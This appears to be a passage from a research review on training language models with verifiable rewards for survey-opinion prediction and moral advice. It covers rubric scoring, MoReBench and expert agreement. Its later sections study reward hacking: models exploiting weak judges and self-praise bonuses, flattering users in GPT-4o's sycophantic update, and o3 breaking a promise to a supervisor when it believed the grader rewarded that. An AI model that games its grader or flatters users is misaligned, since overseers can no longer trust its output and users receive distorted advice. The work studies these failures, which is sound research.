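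The views of small minorities can also be lost. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove extreme reward models while making calibration only slightly worse. If 95 percent of people always agree and the same 5 percent always dissent, removing the dissenters' reward model adds an error of only 0.05² = 0.0025. This is useful if the dissenters want dangerous answers, but the error would be just as small if they were a religious minority with an unusual but reasonable view.

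None of these calibrated rewards came from a judge trained with RLVR. RLVR could train a judge to predict the percentage of people who would prefer A, with a Brier score as the reward. Computing that score would require only one vote per pair.

### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A vote says which answer won, whereas a rubric says what each answer should contain. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, used rubrics as rewards for moral reasoning. If criterion i has weight w_i, and j_i is 1 when the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, the reward is

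r = (Σ w_i j_i over positive weights) / (Σ w_i over positive weights) − (Σ |w_i| j_i over negative weights) / (Σ |w_i| over negative weights).

One of their dilemmas concerns a fashion blogger. A brand has sent the blogger a poor dress and offers career opportunities in return for a good review. An invented rubric for this case might be:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes that readers rely on the blogger's honesty | +3 | Yes |
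| Weighs the lost career opportunities | +2 | No |
| Suggests private feedback to the brand | +1 | Yes |
| Advises the blogger to mislead readers | −3 | No |
| Makes unsupported accusations against the brand | −1 | Yes |

The answer earns 4 of the 6 positive points and incurs 1 of the 4 negative points, so its reward is 4/6 − 1/4, or about 0.42. GRPO can use this number instead of 1 or 0. Rubric scores take many values, so a group of eight answers will rarely have identical rewards, and the model can learn from most groups.

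Dividing the positive and negative totals separately makes each negative criterion count heavily when there are few of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used rubrics with about 23 criteria on average, of which about two have negative weights. If those two have equal weights, triggering one of them lowers the score by 0.5, as much as missing half of all the positive points.

### Training on MoReBench

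The rubrics come from *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI agent has to act on its own. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful to the answer) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed every rubric. A separate set of 150 examples, MoReBench-Theory, tests whether a model can reason within a given moral theory, such as Kantian deontology or Aristotelian virtue ethics.

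RLVR needs a huge number of rubric checks, and using GPT-5 for all of them would have been too expensive. So Zhang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 mark a sample of answers and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to reproduce its marks. The small judge's marks matched GPT-5's 87 percent of the time on the main dilemmas and 69 percent on MoReBench-Theory. If these figures refer to individual criteria, and errors are equally likely in both directions, J is about 0.74 for the main dilemmas and 0.38 for the theory questions. These values measure agreement with GPT-5, whose marks differ from experts' on some criteria.

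Zhang, Liu and colleagues then compared five training algorithms. Four train a model to maximize the reward: PPO, GRPO and two newer methods, REINFORCE++ and DAPO. The fifth, FlowRL, trains it to produce each answer with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), so that several good answers remain likely. The researchers expected FlowRL to do best, because moral dilemmas seem to allow more than one good answer. The table shows the average score per answer.

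| Algorithm | Main dilemmas, Qwen2.5 7B | Main dilemmas, Llama 3.1 8B | Theory, Qwen2.5 7B | Theory, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | **0.67** | **0.69** | **0.76** | **0.74** |

DAPO came first every time, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment does not inherently require diversity-preserving algorithms. The other results support this conclusion less, because FlowRL, which is designed to preserve diversity, beat PPO and GRPO in all four columns and REINFORCE++ in three. DAPO is a version of GRPO with changes to clipping and sampling, so its lead over FlowRL may come from those changes.

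### Diversity of texts and diversity of opinion

The average score is also a poor test of diversity, because a model that gave the same excellent answer every time would get the highest possible average. FlowRL is designed to give some probability to answers with lower rewards, so it should score below an equally well-tuned method that produces only the best ones.

For more direct evidence, Zhang, Liu and colleagues converted high-scoring answers into numerical representations of their meaning and plotted them. In the six cases they show, the mathematical solutions formed several clusters, while the moral answers mostly formed one. They also compared six answers to the blogger's dilemma, two each from models trained with DAPO, REINFORCE++ and FlowRL. All six weighed the same two options and recommended an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand.

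This is good evidence that the trained models wrote similar answers, but not of how similar people's opinions are. The rubric had already determined what would earn a high score. If it rewards considering both sides and offering a practical compromise, the best-scoring answers will tend to do both. A person who thinks the blogger should simply refuse to deal with the brand might write a short answer that scores badly.

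FlowRL wouldn't reproduce the spread of human opinion either. It trains a model to give two texts with the same reward the same probability, even if 90 percent of people agree with one and 10 percent with the other. To test whether moral training needs diversity, researchers would need to know how people divide on each dilemma, which these rubrics don't record.

Chiu and colleagues checked whether their rubrics favour one conclusion over another. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a high-quality argument for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group argued for the opposite one. The two sets of arguments had almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55, so Chiu and colleagues concluded that the rubrics don't favour either side.

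The random assignment makes this check weak. Suppose every rubric gave its favoured conclusion 0.7 and the other 0.4. Each group would have argued for the favoured side about half the time, so both would average about 0.55. The gap between the two conclusions' scores within each dilemma would measure bias better.

### How far experts agree

Experts agree fairly well when they apply a rubric someone else wrote. Chiu and colleagues had two experts mark about 7,200 pairs of an answer and a criterion, and the experts' agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.75. If answers met about half the criteria, the experts would have disagreed on roughly one pair in eight. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the judge models tested, with a macro-F1 of at least 77 percent for every type of answer and dilemma.

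The review process did not measure whether experts agreed on what the rubric should contain, because the second expert edited an existing rubric instead of writing a new one. The group was also fairly narrow, with 83 percent of the experts from the United States, Britain or Canada.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that the wording of the criteria greatly affects scores. Under MoReBench's instructions, experts had to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed new wording for those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This process changed 44 percent of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers.

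More general criteria are usually easier to meet, so the higher scores do not prove that the new wording is better. The judgments of what counted as too specific also came from two language models. The result still matters for training because a criterion tied to one line of argument rewards every answer for following it. This may partly explain why the trained models' answers to moral dilemmas were so alike.

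Zhu and Lazar also had models write their own rubrics for 100 dilemmas. Rubrics by three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of the experts' criteria by weight. Rubrics by four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 percent, and an early 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The measure may therefore be too lenient to distinguish a good rubric from a mediocre one.

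Zhu and Lazar also counted the criteria that appeared only in the models' rubrics or only in the experts' on another set of 100 dilemmas, chosen because the experts' rubrics seemed to contain many ideas that the models had missed. Eleven models produced 5,748 such criteria, compared with 2,542 from the experts. Nearly half of the models' extra criteria concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The numbers of extra criteria about consequences were almost equal, at 878 and 917. The study had no second set of rubrics written independently by people, so it doesn't establish how much two philosophers would differ.

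Even experts who agree on every criterion can produce opposite training signals if they weight the criteria differently. Suppose two replies to the question about chest pain both recommend an ambulance, but one uses plain language and the other asks about other symptoms. Under the doctor's rubric described earlier, the second reply wins 8 points to 7. If a colleague swapped the weights for plain language and asking about symptoms, the first would win 8 to 7. In a group containing only these two kinds of reply, the swap would change the sign of every GRPO advantage but not its size.

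Current training methods largely assume that the rubric is correct, according to *C2* (2026). *C2* trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge answers, and lets the judge reject rubrics it rates as untrustworthy. But both models learn from preference labels, so they could treat a rubric that reflects a minority's priorities as a bad one. Developers could first measure how much experts disagree by asking several of them to write rubrics for the same question independently, then counting how often those rubrics rank the same two answers differently.

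## How can a model earn the reward without learning anyone's opinion?

A model can earn an exact-match reward by learning what a person thinks or by finding an easier way to produce the same answer. Scoring with a judge model allows other shortcuts, because the judge can give credit for something the answer doesn't contain.

When a model earns high rewards but turns out badly, the check may be faulty or the reward may be badly chosen. A model exploits a faulty check if, for example, it learns to write answers that a judge credits with points they never make. The check then needs repair. If the check works as designed but measures the wrong thing, the model may be doing exactly what the developer rewarded, and the reward needs replacing. Researchers often call both problems reward hacking.

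### Guessing the common answer

A model can earn much of the reward by always giving the most common answer, without reading the question. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), always predicting the most common vote scored 0.666 on a version of F1 that gives common votes more weight, compared with 0.755 for a language model with no training on the task.

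A model that always gives the most common answer gets a low macro-F1, because it scores zero for every other answer. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reads images, to recognize hateful memes in English and propaganda in Arabic memes. The Arabic memes have four possible labels, and 65.8 percent of the test memes are "not propaganda". Always choosing that label would give an accuracy of 65.8 percent and a macro-F1 of 19.8. ResNet-101, an image classifier that the researchers fine-tuned for comparison, got those scores.

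With GRPO alone, Qwen reached 70.9 percent accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 33.2, which suggests it rarely used the less common labels. Fine-tuning before GRPO raised accuracy by at most two points but lifted macro-F1 to at least 55.7.

A further round of training rewarded the model for matching its own most common answer instead of a human label. The model then called more of the English memes harmless. It recognized 92.2 percent of the harmless memes, up from 87.5 percent, but only 64.4 percent of the hateful ones, down from 72.9 percent. Accuracy barely changed, from 82.0 to 81.8 percent.

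On the political data from Berdoz and colleagues, a constant guess has a macro-F1 of 37.4 for the Swiss questions, 27.4 for the German ones and 23.0 for the American ones. Prompting without training did little or no better on the German and American questions, but fine-tuning followed by GRPO clearly beat the constant guess on all three datasets.

Developers could show the model questions with rarer answers more often, although the model might then give those answers too often. A larger reward for rarer answers would not help, because GRPO's scaling would cancel the increase.

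### Leaning on stereotypes

If the prompt names a group, the model can give that group's typical answer and ignore everything else about the person. On the gun question, answering "a great deal" for every Democrat would match 52 percent of them. When the answer key is the group's most common answer, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, giving that answer earns the full reward. The model has then learned what the developer asked for, but training it to predict individual opinions requires a different key.

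Language models take this shortcut even without training on survey answers. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) gave models 500 profiles, each with four attributes such as age, gender, region and education, and asked them to tick every option that applied to each simulated person. In the answers from two of five models, no simulated person had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1 percent of real Americans. In the answers from two of three models, no simulated German named immigration as an important issue, though 23 percent of real Germans did.

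A typical person of almost any age or region has not been to an emergency room recently, so a model that always answers for the typical person leaves out everyone who has. Across three surveys, the models never chose 66 of the 128 options offered, counting each model's options separately. The prompt included an instruction to give "typical and plausible" answers, but removing it on one survey did not change the number of unused options. When Doudkin instead asked the models for the probability of each option, they gave every option some probability.

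A good test is to score the model separately on people who disagree with most of their group, such as the 13 percent of Republicans who chose "a great deal". A model that relies on stereotypes will get nearly all of them wrong. The test is fair only if the prompt contains something that sets these people apart, such as their answers to related questions. Leaving demographic details out of the prompt, as Berdoz and colleagues did, removes the most obvious cue, but a model could still infer from a few answers that someone is right-wing and predict the rest from the party's positions.

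### Recalling published polls

Pollsters publish their results, and the pretraining data of language models includes much of the internet. A model that has memorized a results table can give the most common answer without having learned why people chose it.

Doudkin compared simulated panels with asking a model directly for the population percentages, averaged over 20 requests. The direct answers differed from the published figures by 6.27 percentage points on average, compared with 12.39 for the panels, and were closer in all nine comparisons. A close match with a published poll is therefore poor evidence that a model has simulated the people who answered it.

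To rule out simple recall, Doudkin calculated results for three narrow demographic groups that no published table covered. Using the national percentages for each group missed by 7 points on average, and neither the panels nor the direct request did better. The models declined to reproduce the published tables when asked, but Doudkin notes that they could still have adjusted memorized figures.

Recalling published survey results is fine if the developer only wants to know what a population thinks about an old question, but it is a problem when a high score on old questions leads people to trust the model on new ones. The best check is to test the model on a survey carried out after its training data ends. A cheaper alternative is to test it on unpublished subgroup results, which researchers can calculate from existing data.

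### Reasoning that doesn't lead to the answer

GRPO reinforces a trace along with the answer it precedes, even if the two are barely related. To test how well traces supported their answers, Zhang and colleagues showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet a question and a trace, without the group or moral consideration named in the original prompt, and asked it to choose the answer the trace supported. The table shows how often Claude's choice matched the answer Llama 3 8B had given, in 1,000 examples from each dataset.

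| Training of Llama 3 8B | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Human-written reasoning | 82.2% | not tested |
| AI-written reasoning | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| RLVR | 77.3% | 70.3% |

RLVR produced the most accurate answers on OpinionQA, but its reasoning traces matched those answers least well. In three cases out of ten, a reader who saw only the trace would have picked a different answer.

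Zhang and colleagues suggest that RLVR taught the model to consider several points of view, which made its conclusion harder to spot. Their evidence comes from Value Kaleidoscope. When Claude failed to recover the answer, it had chosen "neither supports nor opposes" 58.6 percent of the time, although that is the right answer for only 15.9 percent of items. The researchers also read 20 of these traces, all of which weighed different views with phrases such as "on the other hand".

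This is a plausible account of the Value Kaleidoscope failures, but RLVR barely changed the score on that dataset. The fall of almost nine points was on OpinionQA, where the researchers didn't examine the traces. They also don't report how often the same phrases appeared in traces that Claude read correctly. Even if the explanation is right, a trace that presents both sides without settling on one doesn't explain the model's choice.

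The high score for AI-written reasoning also needs some caution. When GPT-4.1 Mini got an answer wrong, Zhang and colleagues gave it the right one and asked for a justification, so those traces will point to the answer they were written to support. The test shows whether a trace indicates the answer, but not whether the model used the trace to reach it.

Reasons and answers can be loosely connected in other models too. After training, Llama agreed with the right-wing American voter that unequal chances in life are not a big problem, but it still wrote in its trace that everyone should have "opportunities to improve themselves". It had earlier used a similar argument to disagree. Berdoz and colleagues also found traces with illogical or invented claims, and models that argued in line with a person's views on one topic but not on others.

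A stronger test is to replace the trace with an argument for a different option and check whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the trace has little influence on the answer. Developers could also give the model an extra reward whenever a second model can work out the answer from the trace. The model being trained might then just state its answer in the first sentence of the trace, so someone would still need to check the reasons.

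### Shrinking rationales

Kmainasi and colleagues found that reasoning can also disappear. During GRPO training, the reward rose while the model's output became shorter, especially on the Arabic memes. Some reasoning traces were eventually empty or meaningless. The reward depended on the label, the format, and the length and wording of a separate explanation, but it did not require the model to reason first.

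The researchers added a reward for traces of sufficient length. A trace of length L earned the full amount if L was at least 150, and otherwise earned

exp(−(L − 150)² / (2 × 50²)).

A trace of length 100 therefore earned 61 percent of the amount, and an empty one about 1 percent. Length beyond 150 earned nothing extra, so the reward didn't encourage rambling. This stopped the traces from shrinking. Starting from a model fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's reasoning had also helped, but only partly.

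Macro-F1 rose from 57.7 to 59.7 on the Arabic memes and from 79 to 80 on the English ones, in one training run each. These small gains suggest that the missing reasoning had contributed little to the labels. The model was still earning its label reward by choosing correct labels, although Kmainasi and colleagues describe the shrinkage as reward hacking. It had dropped a step that the developers wanted but did not reward. A length reward encourages longer traces whether or not they contain reasons, so developers would still need a test like the one by Zhang and colleagues to find out whether the longer traces matter.

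### Exploiting a judge's mistakes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a model exploits its judge during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit.

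| Training judge | New credit that all three models rejected, medicine | New credit that all three models rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The model trained with the weak judge learned to exploit the judge's errors, and by the end of training most of the new credit it received was undeserved. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising.

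The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that an answer only implied, or mistook a related idea for the required one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

Style can also mislead a judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in the reward to observe how a model came to exploit them. They took an ordinary judge's score and added 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature (certain words, a fixed layout, blessings or self-praise). Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, hacked the reward in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The table shows two of the biases, and each post-training score comes from a separate model.

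| Training | Instruction-following score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Models that learned to praise themselves did worse than the untrained model on both tests. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general prompts, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. So a benchmark judged by a language model can fail to detect the decline.

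Wang and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training on the task then reinforced the feature too. In the two runs without hacking, the feature was probably too rare for the model to find by chance. The link between early hacking and good answers is a concern for moral advice, where a respectful tone or a balanced opening often accompanies a thoughtful answer. A model could easily learn to produce the tone or the opening without the thought.

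### Spotting and limiting judge exploitation

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge is always more generous, the gap between their scores stays constant. A widening gap is a warning that the model is learning to please the training judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable the same model found those answers without the rubric. A model that has learned the rubric's criteria should give them a high probability even without it. During training, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the scores from the three stronger models. When the model was trained with a weak judge, the measure peaked midway through training, at roughly the right time to stop,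 while the judge's own scores did not indicate when to stop.

Rubric Dropout, as *RubricArmor* (2026) describes it, leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This should discourage answers tailored to one list. However, a trick that fools the judge on many criteria would still earn reward on average, whichever criteria remain. *RubricArmor* instead repairs defects in the rubric before training, and developers can combine the two methods.

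### Meeting every criterion with a worse answer

A better judge cannot make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against answers from the original model. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent.

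On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain why: 90.2 percent of their weight was for including something and 8.6 percent was for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that requires an answer to recommend consulting a healthcare provider. A model can meet it by adding the same disclaimer to every answer, without any reasoning about safety.

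Moral rubrics may have the same weakness, since most criteria in the MoReBench rubrics also have positive weights. Under the invented rubric for the fashion blogger, a model could earn 5 of the 6 positive points by writing one sentence saying that readers rely on the blogger's honesty but the career opportunities matter too, if the judge accepted mentioning the opportunities as weighing them. The model would score 0.83 without advising the blogger to do anything.

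The trained model really did meet more of the criteria, so the fault in what Mahmoud and colleagues call reward hacking lay mainly in an incomplete reward. More negative criteria would help, although it is hard to list every way an answer can mislead. Developers also need judges, preferably people, to compare answers overall without the rubric. The judges in the study's own comparison were all language models, so it doesn't show how doctors or patients would have rated the answers.

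### Optimizing for user approval

The best-known case in a public product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, saw the problem over the weekend and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

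OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, noted that this was the first time the company had used such votes as an additional reward, and called it risky.

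The tests before release failed to stop the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to that result than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a flattering model will do well on both. The buttons recorded approval accurately, so the model seems to have successfully optimized a badly chosen reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But the company changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so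 it is unknown how much the thumbs-up data contributed to the problem.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good.

Approval could also pull models in different political directions. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) tests this by using OpinionQA to simulate feedback from Democrats and Republicans. It trains models on the 500 of 1,078 questions on which the parties differ most and evaluates them on another 160 chosen the same way. This makes any effect easier to detect but probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions.

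Survey training might encourage sycophancy even without thumbs-up data. A model that learns to give the typical liberal answer whenever a prompt describes a liberal may do the same when a user mentions being liberal and asks for advice. Developers could test for this by asking the model the same question several times, changing only the user's stated politics, and comparing the advice.

### Siding with the grader

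A model may also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking, because a model can learn one particular trick without learning the general habit.

Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that follows its grader and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Any difference in behaviour between the copies then shows whether the grader or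 OpenAI's leadership has more influence on the model.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
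|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model could falsify a report. They also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Its choices changed comparatively little when those other three conflicted with each other, so it had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

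Training a model to reward-hack seems to make it shift further towards the grader's preferred style. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained to reward-hack. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

In mathematics, a model can satisfy a sound grader only by finding the right answer. When the task is to predict a survey response, the model should aim to match the respondent's answer. Using votes or rubric scores to measure good advice is harder to justify. A model that gives whatever conclusion its graders favour will earn the same reward as one that weighs the dilemma on its merits, and testing both on more votes from the same people won't distinguish them. Their advice would differ once the graders' preferences conflicted with the interests of the person asking.

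Højmark and colleagues tested only coding and honesty tasks, and limit their claims to those settings. Their method could be adapted to moral advice by teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs about which conclusions graders prefer. If the advice changed with those beliefs, the model would be basing it on what it expects graders to approve.

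## What should "verifiable" mean when the question is about values?

Lambert recalls in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of the textbook on RLHF, that the *Tulu 3* team first planned to call RLVR "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name suits arithmetic, where a problem has a single true answer, better than programming, where many different programs can pass the same tests, while "verifiable" suits both.

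A survey answer key resembles an arithmetic one, but each of its answers is true only of the person or group that gave it, while the primes below 20 add up to 77 no matter who adds them.

### Five possible requirements

A developer who calls a reward verifiable could mean any of five things:

- A program can carry out the check.
- Asking again would produce the same label.
- The label measures what the developer says it measures.
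- The label settles what people ought to do.
- The people who supplied the label had the standing to decide.

A hypothetical survey question shows how far an opinion label can meet these requirements. A pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen citizens whether their country should decrease immigration, keep it at its present level or increase it. Of these, 48 percent answer "decrease", 32 percent "keep" and 20 percent "increase". A developer trains a model using the most common answer, "decrease", as the answer key.

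The check itself is as mechanical as checking arithmetic.

A single respondent may well answer differently next year, as Converse's interviews showed, but a group's percentages should be steadier, so a label that records the group's answer should be easier to reproduce. "Decrease" leads by 16 points, far more than sampling error could explain, so a second poll in the same week with the same wording would almost certainly give the same key.

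A reliable poll could give a different result a year later. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that measurements change when what they measure changes, as when adults get shorter with age. If a recession changed people's views on immigration, a new poll would correctly show the change, and the answer key based on the old poll would be out of date.

### Does the label measure what it claims to?

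In social science, a "construct" is something researchers cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or political ideology, so they infer it from things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurements capture the construct.

Jacobs and Wallach describe software that some American health-care providers used to find the patients who would benefit most from extra help. The software predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that the neediest patients cost the most. A program can check a cost prediction exactly. But Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with the same needs. In one such system, only 18 percent of the patients selected for help were Black.

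The immigration label could fail in a similar way. Suppose a respondent believes a million immigrants arrive each year, would prefer half a million, and therefore answers "decrease". If the real number is 300,000, this person wants more immigration than the country has now. A model that predicts "decrease" will match the label but get the preference backwards.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The table applies each one to the immigration label.

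| Aspect | What a researcher could ask |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the answers look plausible? For example, do campaigners for open borders mostly say "increase"? |
| Content validity | Can one question cover refugees, students, workers and relatives? |
| Convergent validity | Do the answers agree with those to established questions about immigration? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the answers mainly reflect something else, such as dislike of the government? |
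| Predictive validity | Do the answers predict votes in a referendum on immigration? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the answers fit well-supported theories about attitudes to immigration? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when a developer trains an assistant on the answers? |

A high score on held-out survey answers does not settle any of this. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity from out-of-sample prediction, the test computer scientists usually rely on.

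Some constructs also have conflicting meanings. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as "essentially contested" and argue that many disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness are really disputes about values. Labels such as "harmful" and "helpful" have the same problem. If one annotator calls a joke harmful because it hurts people's feelings and another calls it harmless because nobody will act on it, they have answered different questions. Developers can reduce this confusion by stating which meaning they want annotators to use.

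Judge models need the same scrutiny. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this framework to them, treating random errors as a reliability problem and systematic errors as a validity problem. Running a judge ten times on the same answer would reveal random errors, but not a consistent preference for long answers.

### From "most people chose it" to "it is right"

Even a perfectly valid label would support only some of the claims that a developer might want to make:

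1. This respondent chose "decrease".
2. More people in this group chose "decrease" than any other answer.
3. The country should decrease immigration.

A program can check the first two claims against the survey records. The third doesn't follow from them without another premise, such as that a government should do whatever the largest group of citizens wants. That premise is itself a moral claim, and another poll could show only how many people accept it. Even someone committed to democracy might reject it here, because 52 percent of respondents chose something other than "decrease".

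The respondents' right to settle the question can also be disputed. The pollster asked only citizens, which left out foreign residents and people hoping to immigrate, and the two sides disagree partly about whether those people should have a say. The citizens who answered the poll may not have wanted their answers to determine what an AI system tells other people.

The prompt determines which claim the model learns to make. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates three questions about a situation in which an observer could report someone: whether reporting is right, what people would actually do, and what the model itself would do. Developers could word survey prompts just as carefully. If the prompt is "Which answer did most respondents choose?", a program can check the model's answer against the survey result. The program could run the same comparison for "Should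 the country decrease immigration?", but a match would not show that the answer is correct.

### Delphi and its critics

Researchers argued over this distinction in 2021, when the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations. Delphi outputs "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". It learned through supervised training, not RLVR, but its training labels raise the same problem. They came from 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly by educated, white American crowdworkers.

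Delphi's developers changed how they described their main result. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, gave the same figure as the rate at which Delphi's predictions matched the crowdworkers' labels, and added that they did not necessarily endorse those labels. The later description is more accurate because the test measured only agreement with the labels.

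According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from Delphi after its public launch, and a disclaimer was added to the website within days. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as acceptable, but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to the whole project, not just to these mistakes. The developers had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, which studies what people believe. Talat and colleagues replied that a system that labels actions wrong prescribes how people should act, whatever its developers intend.

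They also objected to averaging moral opinions. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses of an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because an ox has one weight that anyone can verify. They note that prejudice against Roma people has majority support in some parts of Europe, and that many Americans once accepted slavery. Such views change through debate and dissent, but people cannot argue with Delphi or hold it accountable. The crowdworkers could answer for their own judgments, but they don't control the new verdicts Delphi derives from those judgments.

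In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that describing moral opinions isn't the same as endorsing them. They argued that readers can interpret Delphi's output much like the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views by country since 1981. They also argued that conflicting judgments can be a useful starting point. In reflective equilibrium, a method proposed by the philosopher John Rawls, people revise their general principles and particular judgments until the two fit together, so the judgments don't have to be consistent at the outset.

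The comparison with the World Values Survey is convincing for Delphi's dataset but less so for its output. A survey table shows which population was surveyed and what percentage gave each answer, while a Delphi output such as "it's wrong" includes neither. The comparison would be much closer if Delphi had reported the share of American annotators who called an action wrong.

The developers also needed a standard other than their annotators' opinions, so they tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and counted disagreements as errors. The error rate was 1.3 percent overall and 6.1 percent for statements about people of different socioeconomic status. Training on 200,000 more answers, many to questions about gender, race and other identities, reduced the overall rate to 0.7 percent. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Declaration excludes some people's views, such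 as support for slavery.

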